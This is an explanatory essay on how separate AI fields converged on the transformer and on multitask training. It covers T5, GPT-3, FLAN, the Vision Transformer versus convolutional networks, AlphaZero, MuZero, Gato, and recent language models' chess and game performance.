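Since Evans argued in 2018 that data does not carry over between uses, separate areas of AI have merged in two ways. Researchers in speech, vision and language adopted the same architecture, the transformer. Language researchers also trained single networks on many tasks, so that translation and question answering shared weights. The switch to transformers took about four years and met little resistance. Sharing weights was harder, and in an early, careful test it slightly worsened performance on most tasks.

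### What each field used around 2010

A speech recogniser of that time was made of several parts. It cut a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and reduced each slice to a short list of numbers describing the sound. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a chain of unseen states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a phoneme, and estimated which chain most probably produced those numbers. A pronunciation dictionary turned the phonemes into words. A separate language model, built by counting short word sequences in text, chose between words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too".

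In computer vision, researchers put most of their ingenuity into designing features by hand. One popular feature counted how often edges ran in each direction within each small square of a picture. A standard classifier then learned which counts go with a face and which go with a bicycle.

Translation systems relied on phrase tables, which listed millions of short phrases with their possible translations and a probability for each. Programs compiled these tables from documents that people had translated. To translate a sentence, the system pieced phrases together and used a language model to pick the most fluent arrangement. Parsers, which work out the grammar of a sentence, were separate programs that learned from sentences linguists had labelled.

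In his December 2021 thread *The ongoing consolidation in AI is incredible*, Karpathy recalled that vision, speech, language and reinforcement learning were completely separate when he started about a decade earlier. Researchers in one area could not read papers from another, and many of the approaches did not involve machine learning.

This is one participant's memory, and it is a little exaggerated. Speech recognisers and translation systems used the same kind of language model, and some of the IBM researchers who founded statistical translation had come from speech recognition. But a vision researcher would have found little to borrow from either field.

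### Neural networks of different designs

Neural networks replaced most of these methods during the 2010s. The turning point in vision came in 2012, when a convolutional network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals on ImageNet, a test in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The change came later in language, which Anna Rumshisky, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, calls "sort of a latecomer" to deep learning in the 2022 Quanta Magazine article *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*

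All these networks learned in much the same way, by adjusting their weights step by step to reduce their errors, but their layouts differed. In a convolutional network, small filters first find local details such as corners, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. Text and speech researchers mostly used recurrent networks, which read a sequence in order and keep a running summary of it. At each position *t*, the network computes a new summary hₜ from the previous summary hₜ₋₁ and the current input.

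Recurrent networks had two weaknesses. They could not compute hₜ before hₜ₋₁, so even a computer with thousands of parallel processors had to process a sentence one word at a time. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) explains that they also "forgot" words many steps back, which then had too little influence on the translation. In 2014 researchers kept the recurrent network but added a mechanism called attention, which let the part of the network that writes the translation look back at any position in the original sentence.

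### How the transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that kept attention but removed recurrence. The transformer first divides its input into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Self-attention then updates each token's vector with information from the other vectors.

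Take the sentences "The owl spied a squirrel. It tried to grab it with its talons", which Quanta Magazine uses as an example. To interpret the first "it", the network needs to connect the word with the owl. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query of "it" with the key of another word produces a score for how relevant that word is. The scores become weights that add up to 1, and the new vector for "it" is the weighted average of all the values. In matrix form, with one row per token:

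Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here QKᵀ contains the score of every token against every other token, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that the network stops learning. The softmax function turns scores into weights. Suppose "owl" scores 2, "squirrel" 1 and "talons" 0, and ignore the other words. Their weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "it" draws mostly on "owl".

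The original transformer ran eight such calculations side by side in each attention layer, and each could pick up a different kind of relation. After attention, a small ordinary network processes each token separately. The model repeats these two steps in six layers that process the source sentence and six that produce the translation. Attention alone ignores token order, so the designers added numbers encoding each token's position to its vector. When producing the translation, the model masks the scores of later tokens so that it cannot use words it has not yet produced.

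In a recurrent network, a signal between two words *n* positions apart passes through about *n* steps. In a transformer it takes one step, and the computer can process all positions at once during training. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. For a sentence of 50 tokens with vectors of 512 numbers, a self-attention layer needs roughly n²d = 50² × 512, or 1.3 million operations, while a recurrent layer needs nd² = 50 × 512², or 13 million. Self-attention needs more operations than recurrence when the sequence has more tokens than each vector has numbers.

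The transformer scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several networks combined. A smaller transformer scored 27.3, and training it took about a third of the lowest amount of computation that Vaswani and colleagues list for an earlier system. They also trained the transformer to parse English sentences and reported good results, so one design could do two of the jobs that had needed unrelated programs in 2010.

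The attention formula works on any set of vectors, not only those that represent words. Karpathy noted that by 2021 researchers were applying it to words, patches of images, pieces of speech, and the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. In 2022, DeepMind's Gato combined many of these in one network. Karpathy wrote that the architectures across all areas were starting to look identical, with very minor differences, and that about 200 lines of code could define one. Although he worked in vision, papers from every other area had become relevant to him, and researchers could "copy paste" improvements from one area to another.

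### A picture as 196 tokens

Images were a harder case because they contain so many pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and comparing each one with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons in each attention calculation. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the picture into square patches instead. With height *H*, width *W* and patches *P* pixels wide, the number of tokens is

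N = HW / P² = (224 × 224) / (16 × 16) = 196

Dividing the image into patches reduces the comparisons to about 38,000. Each patch contains 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 768 numbers, which the network converts into a vector like those used for words. An extra token collects the information needed to classify the whole image. The rest of the Vision Transformer is a nearly unmodified language transformer.

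When trained on a modest amount of data, ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, the established design. Dosovitskiy and colleagues expected this, because convolution builds in the facts that neighbouring pixels are related and that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. A transformer has to learn both from examples.

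Vision Transformers overtook convolutional networks when both were trained on 303 million labelled images from a private Google collection. The largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large convolutional network. The previous record, also set by a convolutional network, was between 88.4% and 88.5%, so the improvement was very small. The saving in computation was more impressive, as training took 2,500 core-days on Google's chips, against 12,300 for the previous record holder. In a more controlled comparison, Vision Transformers matched the performance of convolutional networks with a quarter to half of the computation.

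Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias", where inductive bias means the assumptions that designers build in. This is Sutton's argument applied to vision, and the trained network partly supports it. The codes for patch positions initially contained no information about the picture's layout, but after training, patches that were near each other or in the same row or column had similar codes. Some attention calculations in the early layers used only a small neighbourhood, as a convolution does, while others already covered most of the image. The network had learned some of the assumptions built into convolution, but it needed hundreds of millions of labelled images to do so.

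Vision researchers had adopted the language researchers' architecture but not yet their training method. Language models learned from raw text, while the best Vision Transformers learned from images labeled by category. A smaller Vision Transformer trained to predict hidden image patches scored about four points lower than the same network trained on labels.

Speech recognition followed with Whisper, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2022. It converts sound to text, 30 seconds at a time. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of recordings, and a special token sets whether it transcribes the speech or translates it into English. Whisper doesn't need the pronunciation dictionary or separate language model that speech recognition systems used in 2010.

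### Language tasks as text to be continued

Language researchers went beyond a shared architecture. They found a way to give many tasks the same form, so that one network could learn all of them. Here is one sentence turned into three tasks:

| Task | Text given to the model | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate into French: The soup was cold. | La soupe était froide. |
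| Sentiment | The soup was cold. Is this review positive or negative? | Negative |
| Question answering | The soup was cold. What was cold? | The soup |

In 2010 these tasks would have needed three programs with different kinds of output: a sentence, a category and a position in a text. Now all three outputs are text, and one measure of error covers them. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T and a model with weights θ, the next-token loss is

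L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is small when the actual next token had a high probability. If the model gives "Negative" a probability of 0.8 in the second task, that token adds 0.22 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss in the same way whether the next token is part of a translation or a label such as "Negative".

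### T5: one format, many copies

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) tested this format systematically in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Their model, T5, received a short prefix with each input, such as "translate English to German:". It first learned from web pages by filling in missing stretches of text, and then from examples of particular tasks. It wrote its answers one token at a time, and the loss covered only those tokens. Even predicting a similarity score fitted the format, since the model could write the number as text.

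The largest T5 had 11 billion weights and set records on 18 of 24 tasks. It set no records in translation. It scored 28.1 from English to Romanian, while the record was 38.5. Its general training had used only English text, and the best translation systems used special techniques that T5 did not.

These results are weaker evidence for a merged system than they seem. After the general training, Raffel and colleagues made a separate copy of the model for each task and trained it further, a step known as fine-tuning. The record scores therefore came from many specialised models that started from the same weights and used the same format.

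They also tested a real merger with a smaller T5 of about 220 million weights. One version had a copy fine-tuned for each benchmark. A second learned everything jointly, and a third learned jointly and then had its copies fine-tuned. Higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Separate fine-tuning | Joint training | Joint training, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE (language understanding) | 83.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
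| SuperGLUE (harder version) | 71.4 | 67.3 | 71.0 |
| SQuAD (questions on a passage) | 80.9 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| News summaries | 19.2 | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| English to German | 27.0 | 25.2 | 27.1 |
| English to French | 39.8 | 36.3 | 39.8 |
| English to Romanian | 27.7 | 27.8 | 28.1 |

Joint training did worse than separate tuning on five of the seven measures, tied on one and did slightly better on one. This looks like negative transfer, but some of the loss may reflect less training on each benchmark. Each separately tuned copy spent 262,144 steps on its own benchmark, while the joint model had to divide its steps among all of them. On the other hand, Raffel and colleagues scored the joint model using its best saved version for each benchmark, which a product with a single set of weights could not do.

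Results also depended heavily on how the tasks were mixed. When every task supplied the same share of the examples, the GLUE score fell to 76.1, probably because the model memorised the small datasets and trained too little on the large ones. None of the tested mixtures matched separate fine-tuning overall.

Another version of T5 was trained jointly on all but one benchmark, then fine-tuned on the one left out. Its scores were close to those of the ordinary method, so learning the other tasks had not made the model worse at learning a new one. But it had not clearly helped either, as one would expect if the tasks shared much useful computation. T5 showed that a single format could cover language tasks without much loss, but it gave little evidence of transfer between them.

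### GPT-3: tasks described in the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3 handled different tasks without a separate copy of the model for each. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer with 175 billion weights to predict the next token in 300 billion tokens of text, mostly from the web. To set a task, they left the weights unchanged and wrote an instruction and usually between 10 and 100 solved examples, followed by the new case. The model then continued the text.

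One set of weights now handled many tasks, though often worse than a model trained for just one. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. The best fine-tuned model scored 89.0, and BERT-Large, an older standard choice, scored 69.0. GPT-3's results varied widely by task. It came close to the record at choosing the cause or effect of an event, but when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing, and rewording the question didn't help much.

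The model did better when a task resembled ordinary text. It scored 86.4% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, up from a previous record of 68.0%, and when given examples it beat fine-tuned models on one set of trivia questions. It translated well into English but poorly into other languages. From English to Romanian it scored 21.0, compared with 38.5 for the best system trained on translated texts. English made up 93% of its training text.

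Whether GPT-3 meets the definition of generality depends partly on its ability to do tasks that nobody had prepared it for. Brown and colleagues tested it on problems unlikely to appear in the training text, such as unscrambling words and using an invented word in a sentence. The full model reliably added two-digit numbers and was usually right with three-digit ones, while the next largest version, with 13 billion weights, was far worse. But they left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one that it met in training. They had tried to remove test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in. Their later checks suggested that this affected only a few results.

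GPT-3 is better evidence than T5 that one set of weights can handle many tasks, because nobody fine-tuned it for each task. It does not show whether the tasks helped one another, because nobody trained a version without translation, or without trivia, for comparison.

### FLAN: training on some tasks and testing on others

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran such a comparison in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took a Google language model with 137 billion weights and trained it further on 62 datasets that they had rewritten as instructions. They sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task. To test the model on one type, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they left that whole group out of the extra training.

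The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw solved examples. That count used the wording of each instruction that scored best on separate data. FLAN also did considerably better on most datasets than the same model without the extra training. This is the better comparison because GPT-3 differed from FLAN in many other ways. Training on more groups of tasks generally raised scores on the groups left out, although adding sentiment analysis made almost no difference.

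Practice on some tasks improved performance on others in the models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but worsened it in models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the practice tasks used up a small model's capacity, while a large model had room left to learn how to follow instructions. If so, T5's poor results from joint training may partly reflect its size, as the model tested had only 220 million weights. However, T5 and FLAN differ in too many ways to confirm this.

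This transfer counts against a broad reading of Evans's claim that data is useful only for the job it came from, but what carried over may have been narrow. When Wei and colleagues trained the model on the same tasks without instructions, giving it "The dog runs." and the French translation with no request in between, it did much worse on new tasks. FLAN also beat the original model on only three of seven datasets where the test was already phrased as an unfinished sentence, so that an instruction added little. The model seems to have learned mainly to recognise what a user wants, which let it apply abilities it already had from reading the web. This makes a collection of skills much easier to use, but it is weaker evidence that the skills rely on the same mechanisms.

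### Whether the architecture or the data did the work

The transformer has a leading part in the history so far. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states the common view that transformers scale better than convolutional networks and changed computer vision as they had changed language processing. Neil Houlsby, who worked on the Vision Transformer, said in Quanta Magazine that transformers or their derivatives would quite likely replace convolutional networks.

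Convolutional networks caught up with vision transformers in 2022, when *A ConvNet for the 2020s* presented ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional design that competed well with the best transformers of the time. The design combined choices that others had examined separately over the previous decade, and little in it was new.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair. Many papers had matched new transformers against the original ResNet, a convolutional design from 2015, and had given the transformers far more computing power. The team at Google DeepMind took a newer convolutional family, NFNet, and trained it on about 4 billion labelled images without changing the architecture. These were the results on ImageNet, with training costs in thousands of core-hours on the same type of chip:

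| Network | Type | Training cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

A change to the fine-tuning raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. Smith and colleagues concluded that computing power and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is flexible enough and trains stably. The computing figures are estimates, and the NFNets were tuned for this chip and ran less well on others. Three of the four researchers had helped design NFNet. Still, differences of a tenth of a percentage point are too small to show that either design classifies images better.

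Hanson's proposed test of architecture looked for gains of 10 or 100 times. The Vision Transformer's advantage was two to four times in the original comparison and close to nothing in this one, so the gain from changing architecture is well below his threshold, at least for image recognition.

James Betker, who trains generative models at OpenAI, went further in a remark that Willison (2024) quotes. After a year of training many such models, he came to think that almost any model with enough weights converges to the same point if it trains on the same dataset for long enough. In his view, a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and the architecture is a way to deliver computing power efficiently.

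Betker reported an impression without measurements, but the T5 paper includes a relevant experiment. Raffel and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed the pretraining text. When they replaced general web pages with Wikipedia and a collection of books, the proportion of exactly correct answers rose from 26% to 51% on a reading test drawn largely from fiction. Translation scores hardly changed. GPT-3's difficulty with translating out of English also fits the mix of languages in its training text.

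Betker's conditions still allow architecture to matter, and it matters more when data or computing power is scarce. Having "enough weights" and training "long enough" cost money, and a recurrent network that must process words one after another may never reach the common point on an affordable budget. With only 1.3 million images, the Vision Transformer and the convolutional networks clearly had not converged.

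The dispute also concerns performance within one field, while consolidation concerns several fields at once. Smith and colleagues grant that transformers may have a practical advantage in using similar components for different kinds of input. That advantage is convenience, because convolutional networks could already translate text fairly well before 2017. Researchers could probably have standardised on another flexible design. If Betker is even roughly right, merging the training data mattered more than merging the designs, and a model trained on text, images and sound together would acquire much the same abilities under any sensible design.

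### Joint models, hybrid attention and diffusion

Developers have since combined these kinds of data in single models. In ChatGPT's original voice mode, one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The language model received no information about the user's tone of voice or whether two people were talking. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which it described as a single network trained end to end on text, images and sound. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models likewise describes transformers that take text, images and sound as input. Capabilities that used to run in separate models behind one interface now share weights, though it is harder to establish whether they also share internal representations.

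The architecture has become less uniform. Full self-attention requires a lot of computation on long inputs, because doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. Some developers have therefore replaced most of the attention layers with more efficient ones that keep a running summary of fixed size, much as recurrent networks did. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, uses the more efficient kind in three layers out of four. However, the Chinese company MiniMax, which released a hybrid model in June 2025, returned to full attention in its M2 model that October after finding that its more efficient attention did worse on complex reasoning.

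Atlas Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, Austin, had expected something similar in vision. He told Quanta Magazine in 2022 that many new models still used the best parts of convolution, and that future models would more likely combine the two designs than abandon either. At the start of that year, a model that combined them already led the ImageNet rankings.

Images and video also show that sharing an architecture does not require sharing a loss. Most image and video generators of recent years are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise ε to a picture, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the spoiled picture xₜ and the noise level *t*. A common form of the loss is the average of

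‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

which is the squared error of the estimate. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Early diffusion models were mostly convolutional. Many later ones are transformers, including OpenAI's video generator Sora, which cuts a video into patches that extend through time as well as space. They share the language models' architecture but do not predict a next token.

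Developers have also swapped the losses usually used for text and images. The image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025 produces pictures by next-token prediction, and in May Google showed an experimental version of Gemini that generates text by diffusion.

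## Games: one learning method for many games, one network for many tasks

Game-playing programs show the difference between a general learning method and a general system more clearly than speech or image models do. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built four programs, each of which needed less human knowledge than the one before. The last used one learning method to master Go, chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and dozens of video games. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, so the network trained on Go could not play chess.

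### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict strong human players' moves from a database of their games. It then improved by playing against itself. Its designers also gave it facts about the board that they considered useful, such as how close each group of stones was to capture. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that a program had to learn from human games or its own because Go is so subtle that no researcher had found good rules of thumb for it.

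AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only from its own games. It started with random moves, and its input was little more than the positions of the stones. After three days of training, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol 100 games to 0.

AlphaGo Zero still contained assumptions that are true of Go but false of chess. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the meaning of the position, so the program turned each position into eight training examples. It also assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, and its designers had tuned its search for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which dropped these assumptions and the Go-specific tuning. AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the random noise that makes it explore, which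 was scaled to the usual number of legal moves in each game.

Chess and shogi were a serious test because they suit a convolutional network less well than Go does. Pawns move only forward, for example, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
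| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish's level after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 of Google's chips to generate practice games. During games it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The match conditions may have hurt Stockfish, which had a fixed minute per move and only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed. The exact margin therefore matters less than AlphaZero's ability to compete at all with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong.

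### How a program learns from its own games

AlphaZero's network takes a position *s* and produces two outputs. One is **p**, a probability for each possible move. The other is *v*, a forecast of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. With θ standing for the weights:

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

The program uses this network to play both sides of a game, and then uses the game to improve the network:

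1. From the current position, it follows a line of moves through the positions it has already examined. It prefers moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried.
2. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds this value to the running average of every move along the line.
3. After hundreds of these simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position. The shares form a new set of move probabilities, **π**.
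4. It chooses a move using **π**, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends with a result *z*.
5. Training adjusts the weights so that **p** moves towards **π** and *v* moves towards *z*.

The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where the last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and forecasts a result of 0.2. The search then tries them 600, 150 and 50 times, so **π** is about 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is 1.13, and it would fall to 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search. Looking ahead showed that the first move was better than the network's favourite, and training makes the network more likely to suggest that move next time. The next search then starts from better suggestions.

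This loop requires a way to work out the position after each move and a way to score a finished game. It does not require human judgments about good play, which is why it worked for chess as well as Go. But few practical problems come with exact rules, a clear winner and the chance to practise millions of times.

### MuZero and the rules of the game

AlphaZero needed the rules during its search to work out where each candidate move would lead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that learns a model to use in place of the rules. One function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers. A second takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any points scored. A third uses a list to predict good moves and the likely outcome. The lists do not have to describe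 the real board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions.

The rules still supplied MuZero with the legal moves in the actual position and the result of each game, but MuZero relied on its own predictions to look ahead.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also played 57 games for the Atari 2600 home console, where programs that plan ahead had previously done badly. Its median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, against 1,921% for the previous best method, which it beat in 42 games. Search helped much less in the Atari games than in Go, and gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

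These programs fit Sutton's argument better than Deep Blue did, because the designers kept removing human expertise and the results stayed as good or improved. However, the games shared only the learning method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights, so the shogi network could not use anything the chess network had learned about trapping a king, even though both games involve it. The MuZero team also used somewhat different settings for Atari, with 50 simulations per decision instead of 800. Because each trained network played only one game, the experiments could not reveal any transfer between games.

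### Gato: 604 tasks in one set of weights

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single network, Gato, to do many tasks. Using the same set of about 1.2 billion weights, Gato played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. It did not learn these tasks by trial and error.

Gato is a transformer that predicts the next token, like a language model. Reed and colleagues turned all its data into tokens: words, patches of screen images, button presses, and the forces applied to a robot's joints. The loss covered only text and actions, so Gato did not learn to predict what it would see next. About 85% of its training sequences came from games, simulations and robots. Most of that was recorded behaviour of specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on one task or a small group of tasks. The team found it useful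 to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% as well as the expert. Training one model to reproduce the outputs of others is called distillation, and developers of language models use it too.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's score. It normally began each task with a recorded demonstration in its prompt. Half of a specialist's score can mean very different things in different games, so the Atari results, which are compared with human scores, are easier to interpret. Gato did at least as well as the average human on 23 Atari games. When Reed and colleagues trained the same design only on 51 Atari games, it beat the average human on 44. On the other seven, the experts that supplied the training recordings had also scored below the human average.

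Merging therefore left Gato doing well at about 20 fewer games. This may be partly because under a fifth of its training sequences came from Atari, and partly because the team had limited its size so that it could control a robot in real time. Either way, training on captions and robot arms did not make up for the reduced training on Atari.

To measure transfer directly, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of training. They then trained smaller versions of Gato, with 364 million weights, on different mixtures of data and fine-tuned each on a limited number of demonstrations of the missing task. The comparison was with a network that had no earlier training:

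| Missing task | Trained on everything | Trained on similar tasks only | Trained on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling a part with a simulated arm | Best, by less | Second best | Worse than no training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Near the maximum | Near the maximum | Some benefit |
| Boxing on the Atari | Worse than no training | Worse than no training | Worse than no training |

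Broad training clearly helped with the pole task, and training on photographs seems to have helped with a 3D world that looks fairly natural. Earlier training hurt performance on Boxing, which looked unlike anything else in the data. In a separate test with the real robot, the full Gato learned from 500 demonstrations to stack a blue block on a green one, having previously seen only red stacked on blue. It succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on the new demonstrations alone. The gain was large, but the two stacking tasks were nearly identical.

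None of these tests measured whether Gato could do a new task without further training. The team had hoped Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, but it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, too few for an informative demonstration.

### The argument over Gato

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, claimed after the results that general intelligence was now only a matter of scale. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, an essay about the announcement, disputes this and describes the wider argument. Reed and colleagues had some evidence for de Freitas's view, since they compared networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion weights and found that performance rose consistently with size. But they measured this on tasks the networks had trained on, so it shows that a bigger network can perform better across the tasks it has learned, and gives little evidence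 about tasks outside the collection.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since humans are specialised too. He considered human-level AI a useful goal, but thought researchers still lacked some fundamental concepts and did not know what they were. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, dismissed the approach behind Gato as "Alt-intelligence". He has long argued that progress requires combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which programs manipulate explicit rules and facts.

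The O'Reilly essay questions whether thousands or even millions of tasks would be enough for general intelligence if 600 are not, and whether anyone could list them. It also notes that Gato generally did worse than systems built for one purpose. Reed and colleagues had a partial answer to the first objection, because they did not propose to train on every task. They hypothesized that an agent with enough skills could learn others from a little extra data. The blue block result supports this hypothesis, but the boxing result does not.

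On this evidence, Gato was closer to a compressed collection of specialists, with some sharing between similar skills. Its abilities came mostly from agents that already had them, and it usually performed worse than those agents. When Reed and colleagues examined activity halfway through the network, they found that each task formed its own cluster and that related tasks lay close together. This is only weak evidence that Gato was a collection of specialists, because any network has to tell its tasks apart in order to perform them.

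A generalist model can produce some of the training data that specialists supplied to Gato. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot-control model that researchers trained with Gato's procedure on 240 tasks and fine-tuned on 13 more. To teach it a new task, they fine-tuned it on 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations, let it practise and record its own attempts, and added these recordings to the training data for the next version. People still had to demonstrate each new task.

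O'Reilly's own proposal was more modest than general intelligence and required two abilities rather than 600. The essay imagines a chess model joined to a language model, so that a player could ask why the program rejected a move.

### Language models at the chessboard

Researchers have since built almost exactly this. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) joined a small language model to the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. Extra layers let the language model use the chess network's internal activity as it writes. The combined model, QUEEN, has about 4 billion weights, perhaps a thousandth as many as the largest general models.

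They measured strength in Elo points, on a scale matched to the ratings of the chess site Lichess. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. After 32 games each, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google, came out at 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071. QUEEN reached 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster. The gap of 496 points between QUEEN and Gemini implies that QUEEN would take about 95% of the points. QUEEN in turn plays less well than the chess network inside it.

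General models are therefore strong amateurs at chess, but QUEEN, a far smaller system that contains a specialist chess network, beats them easily. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced that network with a written list of the pieces, an early version of QUEEN fell from 1782 to 514. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the general models better at describing ideas such as forks and pins. It gave itself 3.61 out of 5 and QUEEN 2.76, so a human judge might see a smaller gap.

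Older ratings are hard to compare with these. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated the best model it tested, OpenAI's o3 with little time to reason, at about 758. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of 1750 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Chess skill probably did not fall by 1,000 points from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3. The tests used different opponents and presented the game differently, and a language model's play depends heavily on both. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* also estimated a rating of 2630 for a model with a standard language-model design trained on chess, so the transformer itself does not prevent strong play.

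General models can also improve by adding search, the other half of AlphaZero's method. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Schultz and colleagues reached grandmaster level at chess by combining a language model with search, and also improved results in Connect Four and Hex. A model can also write a chess program instead of playing the game directly. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes chess engines that general coding agents wrote in many programming languages, the best of which reached a rating of about 2096. In that case, the general system does the programming, and the specialized engine it built plays the chess.

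Playing several games with the same weights is a better test of whether a model has a general ability to think strategically. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, had leading models from early 2026 play chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a party game in which a hidden minority lies to the other players. None of the models could use outside tools. Some of their rankings were:

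| Model | Chess (of 11) | Poker (of 10) | Werewolf (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st | 8th | 1st |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th | 4th | 4th |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |

Gemini 3 Pro dominated at chess but lost money at poker over 180,000 hands, seemingly in large part because it played too cautiously. It folded 44% of the time when facing an opening bet, compared with under 8% for GPT-5.2. If the models relied on one strategic ability in all three games, their rankings should be more similar across the games. Some ability could still be shared, since GPT-5 mini did badly at all three.

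The weaker models also had trouble with the rules of chess. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, and often more than ten, after illegal or badly written moves. Most of these errors came after the opening, when memorised sequences run out. A common error was leaving the king in check. The best Gemini model needed a retry less than once in five games.

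### Agents in unfamiliar video games

Gato had to practise each new task. In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) looked at what an agent can do in a game it has never played. They trained a small Gemini model in seven commercial games and three research environments, first on recordings of people playing and then by reinforcement learning. The agent, SIMA 2, gets only the screen image and an instruction, and responds with keystrokes and mouse movements.

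Without the game training, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Training on text and images had given these models little ability to act in a 3D world. After the game training, SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players in many of the games it had practised.

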